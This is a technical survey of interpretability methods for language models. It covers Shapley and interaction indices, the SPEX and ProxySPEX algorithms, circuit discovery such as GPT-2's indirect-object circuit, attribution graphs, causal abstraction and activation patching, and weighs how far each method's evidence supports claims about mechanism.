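All three indices give pairs of bits a positive score at maximum order two, even though no pair has any effect without the third bit. An index limited to order two has no score for the triple, so it distributes the triple's dividend among smaller sets. At an input whose output is 0, every number in the table changes sign.

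### The conflation theorem

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses the parity game to argue that pair scores conflate three roles. A player may contribute something whatever else is present (uniqueness), something that others could supply instead (redundancy), or something that requires others (synergy). The paper's conflation theorem states that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair in the parity game a score of zero, while the Shapley interaction index gives 1/4 or −1/4. The zero scores omit the synergy, and the nonzero scores could lead a reader to mistake it for an interaction between two bits.

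The zeros are correct only if the maximum order is at least three, and at that order both indices also give the triple its full 1/2, so no information is lost. If the maximum order is two, the indices give pairs 1/6 or 1/4 instead. Aghilar and colleagues limit the theorem to parity and to games with no dividends for single players or pairs, and say that it isn't a universal impossibility. Their broader claim, that the remedy is to replace single numbers with a three-part profile, is too strong. Dividends are also single numbers, one for each coalition, and together they determine every payoff. The theorem is about the information lost when only pairs are reported.

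A majority vote, where the payoff is 1 if at least two of three players are present and 0 otherwise, illustrates that loss better than parity does. When the third player is absent, the first two form an AND gate with a second difference of +1. When the third is present, they form an OR gate with a second difference of −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0, and each player's Shapley value is 1/3. An additive game in which every player contributes 1/3 has the same Shapley values and pairwise interaction indices.

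Aghilar and colleagues' alternative keeps the extremes instead of averaging. Let L(C) be the model's expected loss, a measure of its error, when only the players in C are present. The gain from adding player i is g(C) = L(C) − L(C ∪ {i}), and the three parts are

$$U_i=\min_C g(C),\qquad R_i=g(\varnothing)-U_i,\qquad S_i=\max_C g(C)-g(\varnothing).$$

Uniqueness U is a player's smallest gain in any context. Redundancy R is how far the gain can fall below what the player adds alone, and synergy S is how far it can rise above that amount. These three values sum to the player's largest gain. If the loss is 1 minus the payoff, each head has a redundancy of 1 in the OR gate, a synergy of 1 in the AND gate, and a uniqueness of 1/2 in the ADDER. The other values are 0. For pairs, the method records the largest positive and negative interactions separately, so a pair in the majority vote scores 1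 for both synergy and redundancy.

The split depends on the loss as well as the model. With squared loss, adding either of the ADDER's heads first reduces the loss from 1 to 1/4, and adding the other reduces it to 0. Each head then has a uniqueness of 1/4 and a redundancy of 1/2, even though their contributions to the output add. The extremes are also hard to estimate when there are too many contexts to check. If the least favourable context is not in the sample, the estimated uniqueness will be too high.

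The experiments support some parts of the split more than others. Aghilar and colleagues trained small networks on eight inputs with known roles and compared the scores with those roles. The correlation was 0.98 for uniqueness and 0.91 for the synergy of pairs, but only 0.19 for the redundancy of single inputs and 0.26 for that of pairs. They also report that their scores on a trained parity network were up to 411 times as large as the pair scores of other indices. The theorem implies a ratio of only 2 for the Shapley interaction index, because the synergy of a pair is 1/2 and its index is 1/4. The difference may arise because positive and negative scores cancelled when averaged over inputs. A larger score also isn't necessarily more informative. Their other experiments include one on attention heads in GPT-2.

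### Grammar and idioms

Linguists distinguish idioms such as "break a leg" from phrases whose meaning follows from their words. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) tested whether interactions between words reflect this distinction. It compared GPT-2 with BERT, a model that fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides.

Their score for two tokens compares the model's predictions for the full text, the text without the first token, the text without the second, and the text without both. A padding token replaces each removed token. They compute the second difference for every word in the vocabulary, take the length of the resulting vector, and divide it by the length of the vector of original predictions. They call this a Shapley-Taylor index, but it uses only one context, the full text, while the actual index averages over many. For a single output,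 the second difference in the full text equals the sum of the dividends of all coalitions that contain both tokens. In the parity game, this sum would be 1/2, although the dividend of the pair itself is 0.

In both BERT and GPT-2, tokens interacted less the farther they were from each other and from the token being predicted. After controlling for these distances, Singhvi and colleagues found that tokens interacted more when they were closer in the sentence's grammatical structure, and that this relationship was stronger in BERT. Tokens in the same idiom or other fixed expression also interacted more than average in BERT, but in GPT-2 this was true mainly at longer distances.

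These results show that interaction scores can follow linguistic structure that nobody gave to the method. They don't show whether words in an idiom complement or repeat each other, because the scores are lengths and have no sign. Measuring interactions in a single context can also miss redundancy. If any one of three words is enough to produce the same output, removing one or two of them from the full text changes nothing, so every pair scores zero.

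### SPEX

Computing the second difference in the full text takes only a few runs of the model per pair of words, but larger combinations quickly become too numerous to test. A text of 1,000 words contains about 166 million triples. SPEX, the algorithm of Kang and colleagues, searches for the important combinations without listing them all. It can do this because a few interactions account for most of the variation in a model's output, and most of these involve only a few words.

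SPEX doesn't look for dividends directly. It uses the Fourier transform of the value function,

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}v(S).$$

The coefficient F(T) compares the payoffs of coalitions that contain an even number of T's members with the payoffs of those that contain an odd number. It averages over all payoffs, so small errors in them cause only small errors in F(T). The dividend of five words instead adds and subtracts 32 payoffs at full weight, so their errors can accumulate.

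The algorithm has four steps:

1. It draws eight random subsets of the words and combines them in all 2⁸ = 256 ways, with a word dropping out whenever it occurs an even number of times. It runs the model on the resulting 256 coalitions and transforms the payoffs into 256 totals. Every Fourier coefficient of the full game contributes to exactly one total. Since few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
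2. To identify the coalition behind each large coefficient, it repeats the runs with certain words switched from present to absent or the reverse. A switch changes the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of the switched words. Switching only "never", for example, changes the sign of the coefficient for "never" and "fails" but not the one for "acting". A series of switches gives each coalition its own signature of plus and minus signs. SPEX takes the switches from an error-correcting code of the kind engineers use for noisy communication channels, so it can recognize the signature even if a few signs are wrong.
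3. It works with three independent sets of 256 totals. After identifying a coefficient in one set, it subtracts that coefficient from all three, which may leave another total with only one large coefficient. It repeats this until it finds no more.
4. It uses the coefficients it has found as an approximation of v and converts them to whatever index the user wants.

The formulas for dividends and Shapley values in step 4 are

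$$d(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T),\qquad \phi_i=-2\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ |T|\ \text{odd}}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

Only the coefficients of coalitions with an odd number of members affect the Shapley value, which also explains why it cannot distinguish OR from AND. The coefficients for single heads are −1/4 in both games, while the pair's coefficient is −1/4 for OR and +1/4 for AND. In the first formula, an error in the coefficient of a five-word coalition becomes 32 times as large in the coalition's dividend, so a good approximation of the payoffs may still give poor dividends.

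Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, using DistilBERT, a small model that classifies sentiment. They also tested it on questions about passages of text, which a Llama model with three billion parameters answered. They took 100 questions from DROP, a benchmark that requires counting and arithmetic, and 100 from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The players were words in the reviews and DROP, and sentences in HotpotQA. For the reviews, the payoff was the logit for positive sentiment. For the questions, it was a measure of how probable the original answer was.

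SPEX needed 21,504 runs for an input with 12 to 36 players, 31,488 for 93 to 215, and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992. This is a lot of computation, but it grows slowly with length. A text of up to 14 words has fewer than 21,504 coalitions, so one could compute all the payoffs instead.

The measure of faithfulness was R², the share of the variation in payoffs that an explanation predicts:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S(\hat v(S)-v(S))^2}{\sum_S(v(S)-\bar v)^2}.$$

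Here v̂ is the prediction and v̄ is the average payoff. Kang and colleagues estimated R² for each text from 10,000 random coalitions not used to fit the explanation. The table compares SPEX with LASSO, a linear regression that gives each word one score and sets weak scores to zero, and with Shapley values from KernelSHAP. The LASSO results come from LIME, which gives more weight to coalitions close to the full text.

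| Dataset | Players | SPEX | LASSO | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

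SPEX beat LASSO in every group, though sometimes only slightly. For the longest reviews, it used an average of 82 coefficients, far fewer than the number of words. On short reviews, methods that list all interactions up to a given size did as well. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, for example, the best of these methods scored 0.98 using interactions of up to three words, while SPEX scored 0.97. Unlike these methods, SPEX still works when there are too many interactions to list.

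A negative R² means that predicting the average payoff every time would have been more accurate. KernelSHAP may still have calculated the Shapley values correctly, because even exact values can give a negative R². For example, the exact Shapley values for an OR gate with three players are 1/3 each. They predict a payoff of 1/3 for one player and 2/3 for two, but the actual payoff is 1 in both cases, so R² is about −0.9. The axioms don't require Shapley values to predict the payoffs of partial prompts. LASSO is therefore the fairer test of whether interactions improve predictions.

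R² measures only how well an explanation predicts the model's output on masked prompts. A random coalition leaves out about half the words, so most test cases for a 1,500-word review lack about 750 words. An explanation could predict these cases well and still be wrong about the effect of removing one word from the intact review. A high R² also does not show how the model computes its answer, since different mechanisms can produce the same payoffs.

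### Testing an interaction

The interactions that SPEX finds can suggest experiments on natural text. Kang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92% of the time. The two occurrences of "trolley" had the most negative Shapley values. SPEX found a strong negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".

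In a follow-up test described by Butler and colleagues, replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This test is better evidence than R² because the altered prompts are ordinary sentences and the test could have failed. The result supports the idea that the model was responding to wording it associated with the original dilemma. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would show whether the answer depends on all four words or only those two.

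Similar errors can depend on different words in different models. A small Llama model got the same question right only 12% of the time, but one of its strongest interactions was among the words "you haven't yet" in the last sentence, which is about the physical strain that pulling the lever may cause. Removing that sentence raised the model's accuracy to 21%, even though the strain is another reason not to pull the lever.

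### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by also using the fact that when the Fourier coefficient of a group of words is large, the coefficients of its subsets are usually large too. They applied SPEX to 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images and ranked the coefficients it found. When a group ranked near the top, on average more than 80% of the subsets formed by dropping one member did too.

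This hierarchy comes partly from using the Fourier transform. In the AND game, only the pair has a nonzero dividend, but the Fourier coefficients of the empty coalition, each head and the pair are all 1/4 or −1/4. One interaction among several words therefore produces large coefficients for all their subsets, even if the smaller groups have no effect by themselves. The hierarchy is useful for finding interactions, but it isn't evidence that a model builds large combinations out of smaller ones.

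ProxySPEX first runs the model on random coalitions, in which each word is present half the time, and then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the payoffs. A decision tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether "never" is present and then whether "fails" is, and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. Boosting adds many such trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Training picks a tree's conditions one at a time, so trees are good at finding a combination of words when part of it already affects the payoff.

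Together, the trees serve as a proxy for the language model, and ProxySPEX calculates their Fourier coefficients exactly without running the model again. Suppose a tree predicts a when a word is absent and b when it is present. The coefficient of the empty coalition is then (a + b)/2 and that of the word is (a − b)/2. Applying this rule at every question, from the ends of the branches back to the first, gives the coefficients of the whole tree. Adding the coefficients of all the trees gives those of the proxy. ProxySPEX keeps the largest ones; about 200 were enough in the tests on film reviews and captioned images. It may then adjust their values with a regression on the original payoffs. The conversion to Shapley values, dividends or other indices is the same as in SPEX.

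Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs for an input of length n, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 players. They tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 players. It predicted the outputs on masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO on average, and matched the accuracy of SPEX with roughly a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times faster than SPEX on the reviews and five times faster on the images, because training the trees also takes time. With so few runs, SPEX often did worse than LASSO. They also used ProxySPEX to choose which attention heads to remove from a Llama model.

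The trees do badly when the interactions have no hierarchy. Butler and colleagues built artificial games from ten random groups of five players, giving each group a Fourier coefficient but giving none to its subsets. In these games, knowing whether one player is present doesn't help predict the payoff unless one also knows whether the other four are, so a tree has no useful first split. Checking R² on new coalitions will usually reveal this kind of failure.

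## What a circuit explanation claims

Dividends and interaction indices describe how a model's output depends on groups of words or components. A circuit explanation also describes the steps between input and output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat a model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads. An edge runs from one component to another if the second can read what the first has written to the residual stream. A circuit is a subgraph, which they run alone by ablating everything outside it.

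If a model's components are treated as players in a game, the performance of an isolated circuit C is a coalition's payoff, v(C). A full circuit explanation specifies not only C's members but also which components read from which, in what order, and what information passes between them. For example, if heads A and B form an AND gate, A may write something that B needs to read, or both may write to the residual stream for a later MLP to combine. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and so are the Shapley values. Including an edge from A to B in the circuit is a claim that B reads what A writes.

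### Indirect object identification

The best-known circuit completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on over 100,000 such sentences. The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them, and the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. A model can solve this task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads implement this procedure.

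| Group | Heads | Where they act | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and also write the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The last word | Attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
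| Name mover | 3 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The last word | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The last word | Raise the logit of "Mary" if the name movers are absent |

Duplicate token heads find the first "John" by attending to the earlier copy of the same token. Induction heads find it by attending to "went", where the previous token heads have already written that the word before it was "John". The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) then carry the result to the last position. A head's attention depends on its query, a vector that it computes from the residual stream at the current position and compares with a vector at each earlier position. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that they match "John" less well, and the name movers copy "Mary" instead.

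Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads could pass on either the repeated name or its position. To find out, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and patched the outputs of these four heads into the original run. Some altered sentences swapped the first two names, which reverses the position, and others changed which name was repeated. The results fit a simple sum,

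$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T,$$

where P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1 for the original repeated name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Position matters more than the name, and the two effects roughly add, as in the ADDER game.

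The same method showed that the duplicate token and induction heads pass on where the first "John" is. Changing only the position in their outputs had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the names had less than 8%. A high Shapley value for these heads would not have shown whether they pass on the position or the name.

The explanation covers only attention heads, although ablating all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task. It also doesn't show why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". But it did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating both names should cause more errors. Inserting a sentence about Mary before the last clause raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence was about John, the share was 0.4%. Wang and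 colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

Researchers have since described similar circuits in newer models. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, used sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models can complete with "them". Replacing "sister" with "bike" favours "her". They described one set of heads that links pronouns to earlier mentions, a second that identifies people who form a group, and a third that, at the last position, selects the next pronoun. They found the heads by patching but inferred their roles largely from attention patterns, which are weaker evidence than the results of swapping the information a head passes on.

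### Finding the components

Activation patching measures a component's effect by every route at once. If patching the induction heads lowers the logit of "Mary", they may write to the output directly or affect it through the S-inhibition heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates the direct route from a head to a receiver, such as a name mover's query. It uses the original prompt and a second one with three unrelated names:

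1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the chosen head its output from the second prompt and holding every other head at its original output. Record the value that the receiver would take. The chosen head can now affect it only directly or through MLPs.
3. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, and let the model compute everything after it as usual. The change in the logit difference measures the importance of the path.

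Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect the name movers' queries, and so on. They discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The backup group's boundary is somewhat arbitrary. It contains the eight heads outside the other groups whose effect after that ablation exceeded 2%, and only four of them behave much like name movers.

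Later methods automate the search by scoring every edge and keeping the highest-scoring ones. ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) patches edges one at a time and removes those that make little difference. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and 386,713 in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, so testing each edge separately soon becomes too slow as models grow.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together from gradients. If an edge carries the vector e on the original prompt and e′ on the second one, EAP multiplies e − e′ by the slope of the payoff with respect to e. This fails where the payoff has levelled off. Suppose the payoff is the smaller of x and 1, and patching changes x from 2 to 0. The true effect is 1, but the slope at x = 2 is 0, so EAP's estimate is 0. EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, averages the slope over m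 points between the two prompts:

$$a_e \approx (e-e')^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_e L\Bigl(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\Bigr).$$

Here L is the payoff, and z and z′ are the token vectors of the original and second prompts. In the example, x takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 at five evenly spaced points. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8.

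Mask methods instead train a weight for every edge at once, with the aim of preserving the behaviour using as few edges as possible.

### Attribution graphs

A single head or MLP may have many unrelated functions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore use learned features as nodes. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training keeps most features inactive, with only about a hundred active at each token. People can often interpret an active feature, for example as one that raises the probability of a particular word.

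Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. The best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in as error nodes and fix the attention weights and normalization factors at their values for that prompt. This local replacement model has exactly the same output as the original because the error nodes make up any difference, so the match isn't evidence that the mechanisms are the same.

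With the attention weights fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of feature s to feature t is the activity of s multiplied by the strength of the linear connection between them. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. For example, when Anthropic's model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initials, and from there to features for "DAG".

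The largest omission is attention, because a graph can show what information a head moves but not why the head attends to a particular position. For example, in a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". It would also miss the central step of the indirect object circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend.

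Error nodes are another gap because they have no inputs, so nobody can trace them further back. In the graph for an obfuscated request to write malware, almost all the nodes at the obfuscated words were error nodes. The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even when a feature's suppression caused the output.

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features rather than starting at an error node. It was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder with ten million features and 0.37 for transcoders that each handled one layer. On another model, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) raised the score from 0.577 to 0.617 by letting the number of active features vary between layers. Even at the higher scores, a large part of the influence still comes from error nodes.

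Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs against the original model. When they ablated one feature, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. Perturbations had similar effects in the local replacement model and the original model one layer later, but the differences grew over later layers. They therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original model.

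### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests for a circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the components in C are intact, and let M be the full model.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: for every subset K of the circuit, |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| should be small, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage.
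- Minimality: for every component of the circuit, there should be some set K of other members such that removing the component after K changes F substantially.

The OR gate shows that a faithful circuit can be incomplete. A circuit containing only head A is faithful, because the payoff is 1 with or without head B. But removing A leaves a payoff of 0 in the circuit and 1 in the full model, so the circuit is incomplete. The circuit containing both heads is complete. It is also minimal, because removing either head lowers the payoff once the other has been removed.

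The indirect object circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference. It passed the completeness test for random subsets and for whole groups of heads, but a targeted search found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09. Every head passed the minimality test with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful, with a gap of only 0.1, but did worse on completeness.

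The heads outside the circuit also matter. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and raises it by 1.08 when it isn't, because the effects of the two sets of heads interact.

All three tests use only the payoffs of coalitions, so when the players are whole heads, a circuit could pass even if its edges were wrong, as in the example of A and B at the start. The evidence for the edges comes from path patching, and the evidence for the information they carry comes from experiments like the one on the S-inhibition heads.

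### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns that kind of experiment into a general standard. A researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a small program and matches each of its variables to part of the model's activations. The researcher then tests the match with an interchange intervention, which means giving one variable the value it would have on a second input, making the corresponding swap in the model, and checking whether the program and the model produce the same output.

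*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that explain model internals, illustrates this with addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so a program that uses the method taught in school carries a 1. In 30 + 47, it carries a 0. If the program computes 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, it outputs 32. If the model uses the same algorithm, replacing the activations that represent the carry in 17 + 25 with those from 30 + 47 should also make it output 32, which is not the answer to either sum. Ablating those activations is a weaker test, because any wrong answer would be enough to show that they matter.

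The usual score is the share of swaps for which the program and the model agree. For the carry in addition, a method that learns where a variable is located reached 65% in Llama-3.1 8B, at the best layer. Several methods reached between 35% and 44% on Gemma-2 2B. For multiple-choice science questions, the hypothesis that the model first works out the position of the correct option scored higher, at 84% on Llama and 88% on Gemma. The low scores for addition may mean that the models don't carry in this way, or that the methods didn't find the right activations. The high scores are better evidence about mechanism than faithfulness scores are, but they apply only to the tested inputs, which exclude questions the model got wrong.

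### How the methods compare

*MIB* also compares methods for finding circuits. With ∅ for the model with every component ablated, it defines faithfulness as

$$f(C)=\frac{v(C)-v(\varnothing)}{v(N)-v(\varnothing)},$$

where the payoff v is a logit difference and N is the full model. One of its scores, CMD, is the average distance between f and 1 over circuits that range from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so lower is better. The last column of the table uses a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the probability that a method scores a random edge of that circuit above a random edge outside it.

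| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

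Patching each edge measures its effect exactly, but it did worse than its approximations on Qwen and on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that they used fewer examples for patching because it was so slow, and that the effects of removing edges separately may not predict the effect of removing them together.

Low CMD scores are also weak evidence about small circuits, because circuits with less than 5% of the edges make up only a twentieth of the range of sizes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examined circuits this small that EAP found for indirect object identification in GPT-2. Their faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to 0.42 depending on the wording of the sentences.

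*MIB*'s other score, CPR, averages f itself, so it rewards circuits that outperform the model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its attribution scores by training, beat the runner-up on CPR by 45.9% to 343.0%. But the runner-up already scored 1.95, whereas circuits that matched the model at every size would score 1. Such gains show that a method is good at finding components that favour the correct answer, which is different from reproducing what the model does.

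Wu and Barez look for the circuit behind the answer to a single prompt. They score a circuit by how far its payoff is from the model's, relative to how much the payoff differs between the original and corrupted prompts. A perfect match scores 1, and the minimum is 0. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, EAP-IG needed 51.7% of the small Llama model's edges to reach an average score of 0.6. They then wrote nine paraphrases of each question with GPT-4o, derived a circuit from each version, and kept the one that best matched the model on the original question. This method needed only 1.3% of the edges.

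Choosing the best of ten circuits by the same score that is reported will raise that score even if the circuits differ only by chance. Two further experiments suggest that the circuits differ by more than chance. For one indirect object sentence, all the circuits shared 66 of the 500 edges. In a test on gender bias, ablating gender-related features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst.

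Most of these methods need a carefully designed second prompt, and the choice of prompt affects the circuit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, avoid the second prompt with Spectral Circuit Analysis. It computes the gradients of a task's loss with respect to the model's weights for many prompts and their paraphrases, finds the main directions these gradients share within each layer, and ranks heads by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks, the rankings were about as good as those of EAP and its variants. On the indirect-object task, its top ten heads were all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit, as were EAP-IG's. But the method ranks heads without identifying the edges between them, so it can locate the parts of a circuit but not show how they work together.

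Researchers often use faithfulness to choose which circuit to interpret. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, applies EAP-IG to four models and selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested this criterion by running four discovery methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks. The more faithful of two circuits sometimes did worse in held-out tests, even when the same method had found both and they were the same size.

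## Activation patching as a cooperative game

Activation patching and the Shapley value both measure how a model's output changes when one component switches between two states. A patching experiment makes the switch in one context, with everything else held in a single condition, while the Shapley value averages the change over many contexts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the ways a cause affects an outcome, to work out what patching measures. Their quantities translate directly into Shapley values and dividends, although they mention neither.

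### One component and its bypass

Let M be one component, such as an attention head. M adds its output to the residual stream, which also carries information that reached the same point by other routes, including the output of earlier layers and of the other heads in M's layer. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call these other routes the bypass. M and its bypass B can be treated as the two players in a game. A player is present when it carries its activations from the clean prompt, and absent when it carries those from a corrupted prompt. The later layers compute the payoff from the sum of the two players' activations.

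| Players present | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Neither | Run the corrupted prompt |
| M only | Run the corrupted prompt, but give M its clean activation |
| B only | Run the clean prompt, but give M its corrupted activation |
| M and B | Run the clean prompt |

Comparing the first two rows is called denoising, and comparing the last two is called noising. Denoising measures what M contributes when it joins first, or its pure indirect effect (PIE). Noising measures what M contributes when it joins last, or its natural indirect effect (NIE):

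$$\text{PIE}=v(\{M\})-v(\varnothing),\qquad \text{NIE}=v(\{M,B\})-v(\{B\}).$$

The difference between them is the interaction effect (INT):

$$\text{INT}=\text{NIE}-\text{PIE}=v(\{M,B\})-v(\{M\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing).$$

This is the dividend of the pair. As in the two-head games, the Shapley value of M is the average of the two scores:

$$\phi_M=\frac{\text{PIE}+\text{NIE}}{2}=\text{PIE}+\frac{\text{INT}}{2}.$$

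Denoising therefore gives M none of the dividend, noising gives M all of it, and the Shapley value splits it equally between M and the bypass. Most patching studies use noising.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured PIE and NIE for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect object prompts, where each corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names. The table shows some of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9, counting both from zero. The last column is the average of the PIE and NIE columns and is not in the paper.

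| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1.43 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 | 0.60 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 0.31 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 0.60 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 0.55 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.27 |
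| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | −1.43 |

Pasting L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run has a large effect because it raises the logit of the correct name. Removing L9H9 from the clean run has little effect because the rest of the model already favours that name. L5H5 helps other heads find the repeated name, so removing it from the clean run has a large effect. Pasting its clean output into a corrupted run has almost no effect, because those heads have no correct name to copy there.

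L10H0 and L8H6 both have a Shapley value of 0.60, although L10H0 copies the name to the output and L8H6 changes where the name movers attend. The dividend distinguishes them, at −0.443 for L10H0 and 1.236 for L8H6, just as it distinguishes an OR gate from an AND gate.

These Shapley values come from a game in which the whole bypass is a single player. If all 144 heads were players, coalitions could contain only some of the other heads, and L9H9's value could be far from 1.43. Each row of the table also comes from a different game, so efficiency does not constrain the sum of different heads' values.

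### Why the two rankings differ

INT depends on how much the change of prompt moves M and its bypass, and on how curved the rest of the model is between those states. If δ_M and δ_B are the two changes in activation, then

$$\text{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B,$$

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the payoff with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four experiments. INT is zero if either activation stays the same or if the later layers act linearly on this region. In both cases PIE, NIE and the Shapley value are equal, and a single patching experiment gives all three.

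Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of heads by PIE and NIE on five sets of prompts, using models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The rank correlation of 0.996 mentioned earlier came from subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in whether one word is singular or plural. The correlation on indirect objects was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. The correlation on a test of gender bias was 0.603.

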